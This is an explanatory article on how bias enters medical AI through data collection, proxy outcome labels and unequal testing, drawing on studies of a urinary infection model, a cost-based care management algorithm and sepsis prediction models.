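# Bias from Data Collection and Outcome Labels in Medical AI, and Whether Fairer Data Collection Reduces It

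## What is bias in medical AI, and where does it enter?

Medical AI is software that learns from the records of past patients to estimate something about a new one, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or how likely an infection is. Developers give a program a large set of old records that include the outcome, and the program adjusts a mathematical function until its outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible. The resulting software can work well for some patients and badly for others, even if nobody intends it to. *Bias in medical AI* (Cross, Choma and Onofrey, 2024) defines bias as anything that leads an algorithm to "differential or inequitable outputs and outcomes".

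To build a clinical prediction model, developers usually gather patient records and pick one value in each, such as "infection: yes", as the label the model will predict. They fit the model, which then turns a new patient's data into a score, usually a probability. Somebody sets a threshold above which the score triggers an alert, and clinicians act on the alert or ignore it. People make choices at every step, and each can turn out worse for one group of patients than for another. Drukker, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, counted 29 sources of bias in medical imaging alone.

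### One model, from question to bedside

More than three million people a year visit US emergency departments for urinary tract infections. The definitive test, a urine culture, takes longer than the visit, so doctors have to decide on treatment without the result. In *Evaluating the Potential Impact of AI on Urinary Tract Infection Diagnosis*, Iscoe, Li and colleagues (2026) used data from 149,449 visits to nine emergency departments in one health system to build a model that predicts the culture result from a quick urine test.

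Bias can enter when developers choose the problem a model will solve. When a doctor suspects a urinary tract infection, the target outcome is whether the patient has an infection that needs treatment. A urine culture only shows whether bacteria grew, and some people carry bacteria in their urine without being ill. A model that predicted growth alone would steer antibiotics toward the groups that most often carry harmless bacteria. Older adults already get too much treatment for urinary tract infections.

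Bias can enter next through recruitment. The team kept only patients who went home after their visit, and it could use only visits in which someone had ordered both tests, so the data leave out patients whose infection nobody suspected. If doctors are slower to suspect infection in one group, the model is trained on fewer examples of the illness in that group.

Measurement can also introduce bias. The nine departments reported urine results on several different scales, which the team had to reconcile, and a department with cruder readings would give the model less information. Medical history is an even riskier input. Cross and colleagues describe an algorithm that ranks emergency patients for beds partly by their earlier diagnoses. If a patient's heart failure appears only in another hospital's records, the algorithm treats them like someone who never had it and gives them a lower risk score.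 Poorer patients more often have records scattered across hospitals. Iscoe and colleagues left medical history out of their model for this reason.

The team labeled a visit as an infection only if the culture was positive and the doctor's note mentioned at least one symptom. A language model searched the notes for symptoms. In 2,441 visits, the culture was positive but the note mentioned no symptom, so the label was "no infection". Many of those patients probably carried harmless bacteria. But a note can also lack a symptom because the patient could not describe it or because nobody wrote it down, and in 12.6% of the visits the patient preferred a language other than English. If such omissions are more common in one group, they cause label bias, which is an error in the label, relative to the target outcome, that differs systematically between groups. The team repeated its analysis with the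 culture alone as the label, partly to allow for uneven documentation.

The team trained the model with the hospital site as an input, to adjust for differences in reporting. The model could also have used the site as a proxy for the hospital's infection rate, which would make its predictions worse for patients who were not typical of their site. In evaluation, the team compared only the 19 combinations of age, sex, race and ethnicity that had at least 2,000 patients. American Indian and Alaska Native patients made 488 visits, too few to form a group, so the comparison includes no figure for them.

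Bias can also enter at the last stage, when clinicians use the model, because they might follow its alerts for some patients and override them for others. Iscoe and colleagues lowered the alert threshold one percentage point at a time until, at 28%, the model missed fewer infections than physicians did in all 19 groups. But the study used old records, so no clinician acted on the scores.

### Historical, representation and measurement bias

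*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) provides a widely used vocabulary for these problems. Three of its categories concern the data.

Historical bias comes from inequality in the world the data describe, so it can arise even when sampling and measurement are perfect. If patients in one group arrive with more advanced infections because they have no family doctor, an accurate model will predict more advanced infections for that group. Representation bias occurs when the development data contain too little of a group the model will serve. This can happen even with a perfect random sample. In Suresh and Guttag's example, pregnant patients make up only 5% of the sample, so the model learns less from them. Measurement bias occurs when developers use a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for the thing they care about, and the proxy is poor or works differently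 across groups. For example, a diagnosis is a common proxy for having a condition, but it is a worse proxy for groups whose illness doctors tend to miss.

Suresh and Guttag illustrate the difference with two colleagues. One builds a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses them more often in women. She retrains it with additional records of women who had heart attacks, and it improves. The other builds a model to pick laboratory technicians from their CVs, using human ratings as the label, and finds that it scores women lower. He adds many more women to the data, but its scores don't improve. The heart attack model improved because its original data included too few women, whereas the hiring model learned from raters who had marked women down, and the added CVs came with ratings biased in the same way.

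Collecting more data changes who is in the sample, but each new record is still measured the same way. An earlier version of the paper, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), adds that purely random measurement error averages out with enough data, but error that depends on the group does not. So whether better data collection can help a given model depends first on which of these problems the model has.

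### Sensitivity, AUC and calibration

The three main measures of whether a model serves groups equally are sensitivity, AUC and calibration by group. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model identifies, and the share it misses is the false negative rate. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, and the measure doesn't depend on a threshold. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) defines calibration by group as predicted risk matching actual risk within each group, so among patients in a group with a score of 20%, one in five should have the condition.

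The table shows 400 invented emergency patients. Half of Group A and a fifth of Group B have an infection. The model raises an alert at a predicted risk of 50% or more.

| Group | Predicted risk | Patients | Infected | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75 | 60 | Yes |
| A | 50% | 50 | 25 | Yes |
| A | 20% | 75 | 15 | No |
| B | 50% | 48 | 24 | Yes |
| B | 20% | 50 | 10 | No |
| B | 6% | 102 | 6 | No |

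The model is calibrated in both groups, meaning its predicted risks match the observed infection rates (for example, 60 of 75 patients at 80% risk and 24 of 48 at 50% risk), and its AUC is 0.78 in both. Yet it detects 85 of the 100 infections in Group A (85% sensitivity) and only 24 of the 40 in Group B (60%). Lowering Group B's threshold to 20% would raise its sensitivity to 85%, but a patient with a 20% risk would then trigger an alert in Group B and not in Group A.

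*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves that this holds beyond the example in the table. Let p be the share of a group that has the condition, x the average score of the members who have it, and y the average score of those who don't. The core of the proof is that if the scores are calibrated, the group's average score equals p, so px + (1 − p)y = p. Rearranged, that is y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p). If x and y are the same in two groups, p must be the same too, unless the model is perfect. So when one group has more of the disease, an imperfect but calibrated model must give different average scores to the two groups' ill patients, their healthy patients, or both. In the table, infected patients average a score of 64% in Group A and 36% in Group B.

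Someone therefore has to decide which measure matters most for the task. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, reports all the common criteria and lets the hospital decide which failures are unacceptable. That seems right, since missing a case of sepsis and prescribing a needless antibiotic are different kinds of harm.

The second decision, which is easier to overlook, is which groups to compare. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, reviewed 73 healthcare studies and found that 90% compared demographic groups, while 5% compared hospitals or equipment. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) suggests that such comparisons can miss large disparities. It used an algorithm to search for groups of patients on whom chest X-ray models behaved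 unusually, and sensitivity across those groups ranged from 0.10 to 0.98. In one group, the model reported an enlarged heart in nearly everyone, healthy or not. Among groups defined by recorded patient data, the largest gap was far smaller, with sensitivity for Black patients 0.13 above the average.

### Misleading cues, single thresholds and new hospitals

Even with sound data, a model can learn in training to rely on a cue that happens to accompany the disease. Researchers call this shortcut learning. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists known cases in which the scanner model strongly predicted hip fracture in one dataset and imaging AI models relied on chest drains or rulers visible in the picture. The first version of a sepsis model from Epic, which sells electronic record systems, used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects infection already, so the cue is weakest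 for the patients who most need an alert.

Race can act as a cue of this kind. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, adding race to the inputs of a model that predicted which emergency patients would be admitted lowered its sensitivity for Black and Hispanic patients. Staff decide whom to admit, so a model with access to race may learn their past admission habits along with signs of illness. Removing the race field does not guarantee that a model cannot infer race from other data. Sybil, a model that estimates lung cancer risk from CT scans, can also infer a patient's sex, weight and smoking status from the scan.

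Thresholds can cause the kind of problem shown in the invented table. A model in *Explainable Classification Models for Identifying Elevated Gastrointestinal Symptom Burden in Honduran Communities* used one threshold for everyone and caught under a third of the adolescents with symptoms, but most of the adults over 40 who had them. Prevalence ranged from 31% to 57% across the age bands. Recalibrating the model did not help the adolescents, because their lower predicted risks were accurate. Separate thresholds for each age band equalised detection but caused more false alarms among the young.

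Differences in prevalence do not always explain gaps in performance between groups. *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (Gaur, Vitale and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that scores lung nodules. At 90% specificity (the share of healthy patients the model correctly does not flag), its sensitivity was 0.39 for Black participants and 0.69 for White participants, and the available clinical risk factors did not account for the gap. The figure for Black participants is uncertain because it is based on only 28 malignant scans, though the two confidence intervals do not overlap. Sybil, a model trained on data from the same screening trial, had a different gap, with an AUC of 0.88 for women and 0.81 for men. This hints that gaps depend on choices in model development as well as on who was in the trial.

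Equipment can have the same effect as demography. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports that the same cut-off flagged 5.0% of cases from Philips machines and 23.5% of those from Siemens machines. Of the 16 screening-detected cancers that fell below the cut-off, 12 were imaged on Philips machines.

Moving a model to a new hospital changes the patients, equipment and working habits at once. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the AUC of Epic's first sepsis model ranged from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83 in outside tests. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested its successor on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The new version did better in all four, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92.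 But the cut-off score that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, even though each site had tuned the model to its own past patients. A hospital that copied another's cut-off could miss many more cases than it expected. Within each site, Wong and colleagues found no major gap by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond what differing sepsis rates would explain.

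### Performance gaps and health disparities

The discussion so far concerns performance gaps, which are differences in how well a model works for different groups. Disparities in care or health are differences in what happens to patients. One can occur without the other, and much loose argument about fair AI comes from treating one as evidence of the other.

A model whose accuracy varies across groups might still leave every group better off than it is now. At its 28% threshold, the urinary infection model made fewer errors of both kinds than physicians in every group, by the study's indirect measure of what physicians had diagnosed. One measure of its accuracy varied somewhat more across groups than the physicians' did, although the estimates are too imprecise to show which was more even. Conversely, in Canada, a model that reads CT scans equally well for everyone would still mostly benefit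 people in cities, because fewer than 20% of rural emergency departments have their own CT scanner (Gao, Chou and colleagues, 2024, *What is Fair?*).

Clinicians decide how to act on a model's output, and their decisions can widen or narrow a gap between patient groups. Some trust the model too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The review reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. If a model's errors are concentrated in one group, this kind of deference carries those errors into that group's care.

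There is less evidence on whether clinicians respond differently to different patients. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* cites earlier work in which clinicians accepted alerts more readily for patients over 65 and for those with several chronic conditions. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* (Viswanadham, Jones and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.8 million alerts in New York primary care, though it covered decision support in general, not just AI. Clinicians acted on about 15% of the alerts. After adjustment for the type of alert and the clinician, the patient's race made no significant difference to how often clinicians acted, but they acted slightly less often on alerts for women. There were bigger differences in which alerts appeared. Relative to preventive-care reminders, medication alerts were less than half as likely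 to appear for Black patients as for White patients.

### Why a wrong label is hard to see

Anyone can detect a shortage of data by counting the patients in each group. A small group also produces wide confidence intervals, as the 28 malignant scans did. If the labels are sound, testing also reveals the model's extra errors in that group.

Testing can fail to reveal a biased label, because developers usually take their test data from the same records as their training data. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups have an infection, but only 90 in the first group and 60 in the second have it in their records. A model that reproduces the records exactly will have a measured sensitivity of 100% in both groups, but its real sensitivity is 90% in the first and 60% in the second. The 40 patients it misses in the second group count as correct answers. A better model that found them would score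 worse, because each would count as a false alarm. Adding more records of the same kind would make the measured sensitivity more precise without correcting the error.

Something similar happened with a commercial algorithm that used the cost of care to decide which patients needed extra help. It gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill White patients, and *KAISEN* notes that its aggregate metrics did not show this disparity. Wong and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in the sepsis study. Their label required a culture and antibiotics, so it left out any patient with sepsis whom nobody treated. To find such errors, researchers need a separate measurement of the target outcome, such as a blood test given to everyone regardless of what the doctor suspected.

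## What happens when the outcome is a poor stand-in or loosely defined?

The researchers who examined the cost-based algorithm could see its inputs, scores and label, as well as the patients' later health, all of which vendors usually keep private. US health systems use tools of this kind to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

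### Cost in place of need

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of these tools at a large academic hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015. Their main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The tool used one year's insurance claims to score each patient for the next year, and did not use race as an input. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically put forward for the programme. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, their primary care doctor received a prompt to consider it.

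The team checked the scores against health by counting each patient's active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions and White patients had 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had systolic blood pressure 5.7 mmHg higher and HbA1c, a measure of long-run blood sugar, 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on earlier research, the team estimated that a blood pressure gap of that size corresponds to a 7.6% difference in mortality, and the HbA1c gap to a 30% difference.

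The team then simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically referred patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The label, a patient's total medical spending in the coming year, explains the gap. The tool predicted spending well for both groups. At the median score, spending was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The score was therefore calibrated for cost, meaning that Black and White patients with equal scores had roughly equal spending.

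But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients, or $1,144 less when the team held the specific conditions constant. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to reach the same predicted cost. The overall averages don't show this gap. Black patients in the sample cost more on average ($8,442 against $7,540), but they were also sicker, with 1.9 active conditions each against 1.2.

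Everyone in the study was insured, so lack of insurance can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to transport, jobs and childcare that make appointments harder to keep, and to distrust and unequal treatment in the clinic. Black patients had lower spending on specialists and inpatient surgery and higher spending on emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect if they received care late.

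Doctors could have corrected the scores, since they had discretion over everyone above the 55th percentile, but they corrected very little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, a difference well within chance, while picking those with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%.

### Three labels on the same patients

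If the label caused the bias, changing the label alone should reduce it. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data in the same way, again leaving out race. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (spending on emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest in data held back from training.

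| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differ little in accuracy. The model trained on chronic conditions selected patients who accounted for almost the same share of avoidable costs as those selected by the model trained on total cost, but the Black share of the top group was nearly twice as high. A developer could have justified any of the three labels and probably would not have known how much the choice affected which patients were selected.

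The best result here, 26.7%, is far below the 46.5% in the simulation. The simulation ranked patients by the conditions they turned out to have, which can't be known in advance. The 46.5% is therefore better read as a measure of how much the original tool got wrong than as the result to expect from a new label.

The team took its findings to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The team and the manufacturer then replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the sample, inputs and training process the same. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

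Only the label changed, so the result is strong evidence that the label caused the bias. It is weaker evidence about the size of the benefit, because a large improvement was to be expected when the new label included health and the team measured the remaining bias using chronic conditions. The paper describes a plan to add better health measures to a later version of the tool, but it does not report who enrolled under a new score or whether they did better.

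### Why a perfect predictor inherits the error

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) generalize from this case in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*. They argue that an algorithm trained on a mismeasured proxy can reproduce racial bias and spread it at scale, and that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others.

A proxy P equals the target outcome Y plus an error e. Even a model that predicted P perfectly would give different scores to two patients with the same target outcome if their values of e differed.

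Real models are imperfect, but the result carries over to any model that is calibrated for the proxy within each group. Among the members of group g with score s, the average of P is s. Their average need must then be

E[Y | s, g] = s − E[e | s, g].

So if the average error at a given score differs between two groups, their average need at that score differs by the same amount. When cost stands in for need, the error is negative for patients who get less care than they need. As a rough illustration, suppose the $1,801 gap applied at every level of illness. A Black patient with a predicted cost of $10,000 would then be about as ill as a White patient with a predicted cost of $11,800.

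Some errors do not harm the ranking. Random noise averages out, and an error that is the same for everyone shifts every score by the same amount. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) proves that, in linear regression, error correlated with the inputs or with the true outcome distorts the fitted coefficients and makes predictions of the true outcome less accurate.

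The same reasoning undermines two common repairs. One is to give the model more information, including the patient's group. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that uses age, race or ethnicity, and body mass index to predict whether a doctor has diagnosed a patient with diabetes. Black patients visit primary care doctors less often than White patients with the same health-related attributes, so doctors have fewer chances to diagnose them. Including race helps the model predict who has been diagnosed, so it also reproduces the pattern of missed diagnoses. When the scores are checked against an outcome that also includes diabetes found by a blood test, they are miscalibrated by group.

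Adding inputs to a model trained on a proxy can make its predictions of the true outcome worse. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) derives conditions under which dropping an input is guaranteed to improve those predictions. Its worked example is criminal reoffending, for which rearrest is the usual proxy. How heavily police patrol a neighbourhood might strongly predict who gets rearrested but barely predict who reoffends. In medicine, a count of past specialist visits could cause the same problem, since it partly reflects access to specialists.

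The other repair is to fit a separate model for each group. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, define a proxy as biased if the groups have different true outcomes at the same score, even when the score comes from the best possible predictor of the proxy given the inputs and the group. They show that separate models can introduce unfairness when the proxy is biased, because each model fits the proxy's error in its own group more closely.

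Their paper also explains that if a second proxy depends on a patient's group only through the true outcome, two groups with equal scores that differ on that proxy must also differ on the true outcome. Finding no difference proves less, since a noisy proxy can hide a real gap. Obermeyer and colleagues used the number of chronic conditions as their second proxy, which is imperfect because it includes only diagnosed conditions. Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits a year than White patients (4.31 against 4.94), so more of their conditions may have gone unrecorded. If so, the true gap in illness was wider than the recorded 4.8 chronic conditions against 3.8.

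Routine accuracy checks do not reveal these problems. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, recommend that an organisation write down each algorithm's "ideal target", meaning what it should predict, next to the variable it actually predicts. They distinguish algorithms that aim at the right target but miss it for some groups from those that aim at the wrong target. They judge the wrong target to be far more common, though this is an impression from consulting work with dozens of health care providers, insurers, technology companies and regulators, not a survey finding. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* adds that cost would also have passed a conventional test of validity, because it is a reliable and well-measured variable.

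### Several definitions of sepsis

Cost was a precise measure of the wrong outcome, but a label can also name the right outcome and define it loosely. Sepsis, which is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection, is an example. No single test or health record field establishes whether a patient had it, so anyone who builds a sepsis model has to choose a rule for deciding which past patients did.

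The oldest approach to identifying sepsis in health records uses billing codes. Consensus criteria such as Sepsis-3, the current international definition, require organ failure in a patient with a suspected infection. Public health agencies have surveillance rules that computers can apply to large numbers of records. *Defining Posttraumatic Sepsis for Population-Level Research* applied three methods to the same trauma patients. An automated search of clinical data found sepsis in 23% of them, billing codes in 17%, and a national trauma registry in 4%. Agreement on which patients had sepsis was also low, with a kappa of 0.16, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

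Billing codes miss most cases of severe sepsis, and the share they miss varies widely by hospital. *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* compared the codes with chart reviews. The codes caught 10.7% of cases at one hospital and 58.5% at another, with a median of 25.6%. A model trained on pooled data from such hospitals could learn which hospitals tend to record the code. Coding habits also change over time. According to *Sepsis in silico*, sepsis codes became more common in the United States before 2017, while codes for the infections that usually cause sepsis stayed level or declined. Greater awareness and financial incentives may explain part of the rise.

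Treatment-based rules have a different weakness, because they can miss sick patients who don't receive the treatment. In 2017 a group funded by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) introduced a surveillance definition of sepsis that requires a blood culture order, four days of qualifying antimicrobial drugs and a sign of organ dysfunction, such as starting a drug to raise blood pressure. *The future of healthcare‐associated infection surveillance* notes that the definition relies on treatment to detect failure of the heart and circulation or of the lungs. This biases it toward patients who are eligible for aggressive treatment and can get into intensive care. A frail patient whose family has declined intensive care could die of sepsis without meeting either the circulation or the lung criterion.

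Even the Sepsis-3 definition depends on what clinicians do. It requires a suspected infection, but records don't directly capture suspicion, so researchers infer it when a blood culture and antibiotics appear close together in time.

### Do these errors differ between groups?

The studies above show that the choice of definition changes who counts as having sepsis. Demonstrating label bias also requires comparing the label with a better measure and reporting the errors by group, which few studies do.

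*Think sepsis, write sepsis, code sepsis* describes a review of 10,334 charts that found 1,310 cases of severe sepsis and checked which ones had a sepsis code. Women made up 43.4% of the cases without a code and 35.9% of those with one, which implies that the codes captured roughly 30% of women's cases and 38% of men's. The comparison doesn't adjust for other differences, such as how often each sex went to intensive care, so it doesn't explain the gap. Whatever the cause, a model trained on these codes would learn from labels that understate sepsis in women more than in men.

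The study also found that clinicians had written "sepsis" in 88.9% of the charts with a code but in only 29% of those without one. Many cases are therefore missed before coding, when a doctor treats the infection without recording sepsis by name.

The evidence on race is harder to interpret. Studies of US hospital discharge data have generally reported more sepsis among Black patients. One study of Medicare records found a rate for Black men 2.44 times that for White men. *Black-white racial disparities in sepsis* followed a cohort of people living in the community and found the reverse, with Black participants having about a third lower risk than White participants. The studies cover different populations, so the discharge codes may not be the only reason the results differ. The gap in the cohort came from fewer hospital stays for serious infection among Black participants, which could mean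 fewer infections or more people who never reached a hospital. Among participants hospitalized with an infection, the odds of sepsis were similar for both groups.

*Comparison between machine learning methods for mortality prediction for sepsis patients* applied six definitions of sepsis to one dataset, grouped patients by characteristics such as race, and calculated the share of each group that each definition labelled septic. This is a useful first check because if a group's share changes sharply between definitions, the choice of definition matters for that group. But without a reference standard, a higher share under one definition could reflect more illness or more false labels.

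### When does sepsis begin?

Training a model to warn of sepsis requires a time of onset as well as a yes-or-no label, and Sepsis-3 does not specify that time. In *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024) tested three definitions of onset from the literature: the moment the patient's organ failure score worsens by two points, the moment clinicians first suspect infection, or whichever comes first. They trained three types of model on each definition, using intensive care records from a hospital in Boston.

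The data contained between 867 and 2,178 admissions with sepsis, depending on the definition. The best model had an AUC of 0.869 when onset meant suspicion of infection and 0.829 when it meant the earlier of the two events. The weakest model had an AUC of 0.844 under the first definition. If one paper reported the weakest model under the first definition and another reported the best model under the second, a reader could easily conclude that the weakest model was better.

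Most of that difference arose because a small change in the definition of onset time also changed which patients stayed in the data. The team excluded patients who developed sepsis within four hours of entering intensive care, so definitions that put onset earlier excluded more people. When the team applied the strictest exclusions to every version, the weakest model's AUC for suspicion-based onset fell from 0.844 to 0.795, close to its 0.780 for the earliest onset.

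A doctor may need a different time from any of these. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) asked 153 clinicians at three medical centres when they would start antibiotics in vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before Sepsis-3 onset. Cohen and colleagues built their models to look six hours ahead. If the survey's average held in practice, a model that gave exactly six hours' warning would alert clinicians an hour after they should have started treatment. The survey used only eight cases, and people may suspect sepsis more readily in a written vignette than on a busy ward, but seven hours is still a large gap.

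### Predictions made after treatment began

When the criteria for sepsis place its onset late, a model can look accurate by detecting that doctors have already acted. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested Epic's first sepsis model for this problem in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, clinicians ordered fluids, antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used when they suspect sepsis) before the patient met the criteria. The team calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later predictions.

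| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last row is the one that matters for early warning, and there the model did no better than chance, despite an AUC of 0.87 elsewhere that would normally count as good. Blood cultures made the most difference of any single order. The AUC was 0.53 when the team kept only predictions made before a culture order, compared with 0.61 for predictions made before an order for fluids.

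Part of the decline occurs because hospitals know less about a patient early on. The median sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders by the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time they met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that did not use clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, but by less, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's larger drop suggests that it relied on doctors' own suspicions.

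Epic disputes the implication. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that organisations using the model in other workflows had published evidence that it improved patients' outcomes. Both findings could be true, since an alert might speed up treatment that a doctor is already considering. The Michigan result is still more relevant to a hospital that buys the model to catch cases its staff would miss.

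The second version may have the same weakness. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as trained to predict Sepsis-3, with medication and procedures still among its inputs. Its high AUCs at four health systems would be good evidence of early warning only if they held for predictions made before treatment. Wong and colleagues also found that it produced many alerts, most of them false.

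Kamran and colleagues report accuracy for patients as a whole, and a model that performs no better than chance before treatment could be equally useless to everyone. But defining onset by treatment could plausibly lead to unfairness. Suppose two patients start to deteriorate at noon, and a doctor orders cultures and antibiotics for one at 2 p.m. and for the other at 6 p.m. If onset is defined as the time infection was suspected, the second patient's sepsis is recorded as starting four hours later. If doctors are consistently slower to recognise sepsis in one group, a model trained on those times would learn to warn them later about that group, and the evaluation would count the late warnings as on time. Testing this would require repeating the Michigan analysis for each group, ideally with an onset time that does not depend on doctors' orders.

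### When cost is the right target

An insurer budgeting for next year needs to know what it will spend. If some patients will have smaller bills because they have less access to care, an accurate forecast has to reflect that. By this standard, the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied worked well for both Black and White patients.

They also accept that there were reasons to use cost to choose patients. The programme aimed partly to save money, and the patients with the highest future costs might have had the most to gain. The manufacturer was also not the only one to focus on cost. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged them on how well they predicted cost.

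Total cost is a weaker choice of label once the score decides who gets help, even if the only aim is to save money. Care management programmes mostly work by preventing crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Any savings come from fewer emergency visits and hospital stays, so avoidable cost is the better financial label. Predicting avoidable cost instead of total cost also raised the Black share of the highest-scoring group from 14.1% to 21.0%. A budget forecast can also become a rule for allocating money. If a health system divides its money among clinics by predicted cost, a clinic whose patients have always received too little care will get too little money to provide more.

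Need is also a proxy, because the ideal list would contain the patients who would benefit most from the programme. Some very sick people might gain little from an extra nurse. Health systems can't observe what would have happened to the same patient without help, so they assume that the neediest benefit most. Predicting chronic conditions is closer to the ideal than predicting cost, but it still relies on that assumption.

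Definitions of sepsis also depend on the purpose. Tracking national rates requires a rule that works the same way every year. The rule can miss some patients, as long as the share it misses stays steady. The CDC's definition suits this purpose better than billing codes. Problems arise when a developer uses a surveillance definition as the label for a bedside alarm.

### Risk scoring since 2019

The *Playbook* draws on the 2019 findings to give organisations a four-step procedure for finding and correcting this kind of bias: list every algorithm in use and put someone in charge of the list, compare each algorithm's actual target with its ideal one, retrain or retire the biased ones, and set up recurring audits and documentation to prevent new bias. The *Playbook* says that the algorithms its team helped retrain became much fairer and worked better overall.

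It is much less clear how many health systems have stopped using cost to decide who gets extra help. The industry's progress was still being discussed in June 2026, when Obermeyer appeared on *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), a podcast episode from the US health policy organisation KFF. The 84% reduction comes from a dataset, and we would need a count of the labels used in current commercial products, or enrolment figures by race, to show that practice has changed too.

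Sepsis models have changed more visibly. In November 2022, Epic released the second version of its sepsis model, which uses a consensus definition of sepsis as its label and is trained at each hospital. But the survey by Weissman and colleagues suggests that the new label still records sepsis hours after treatment should have begun.

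## How does unequal testing distort the labels?

A patient can meet the CDC's surveillance definition of sepsis only if somebody ordered a blood culture. An equally ill patient without a culture gets no sepsis label. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcome labels that exist only for patients whom someone decided to test or treat. The same problem occurs in lending, where a bank finds out whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it grants the loan.

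Developers must decide how to handle patients who have no test result. If they leave those patients out, the model learns only about people whom doctors already suspected of being ill, and it may not work for anyone else. Many developers therefore keep the untested patients and record them as not having the condition. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) showed how this affects a model when doctors test some groups more than others.

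### Different testing rates and undertesting

Let y be 1 if a patient has the condition and 0 if not, and let t be 1 if the patient received a test and 0 if not. If the test is accurate, the recorded label is y × t, which equals y for tested patients and 0 for everyone else. Chang and colleagues define disparate censorship as a difference between groups in the share of patients tested. "Censorship" here is a statistical term meaning that the true value is hidden.

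A difference in testing rates can be good medicine. If heart attacks are more common in older patients, doctors should test older patients more. Undertesting is a narrower idea, because it compares patients at equal risk. If r is a patient's risk given everything in the record, Group 1 is undertested relative to Group 0 when

∫ max(0, P₀(t = 1 | r) − P₁(t = 1 | r)) dr > 0.

This means that, in some range of risk, members of Group 1 are less likely to get a test than members of Group 0 with the same risk. The "max" stops extra testing at one level of risk from cancelling out a shortfall at another.

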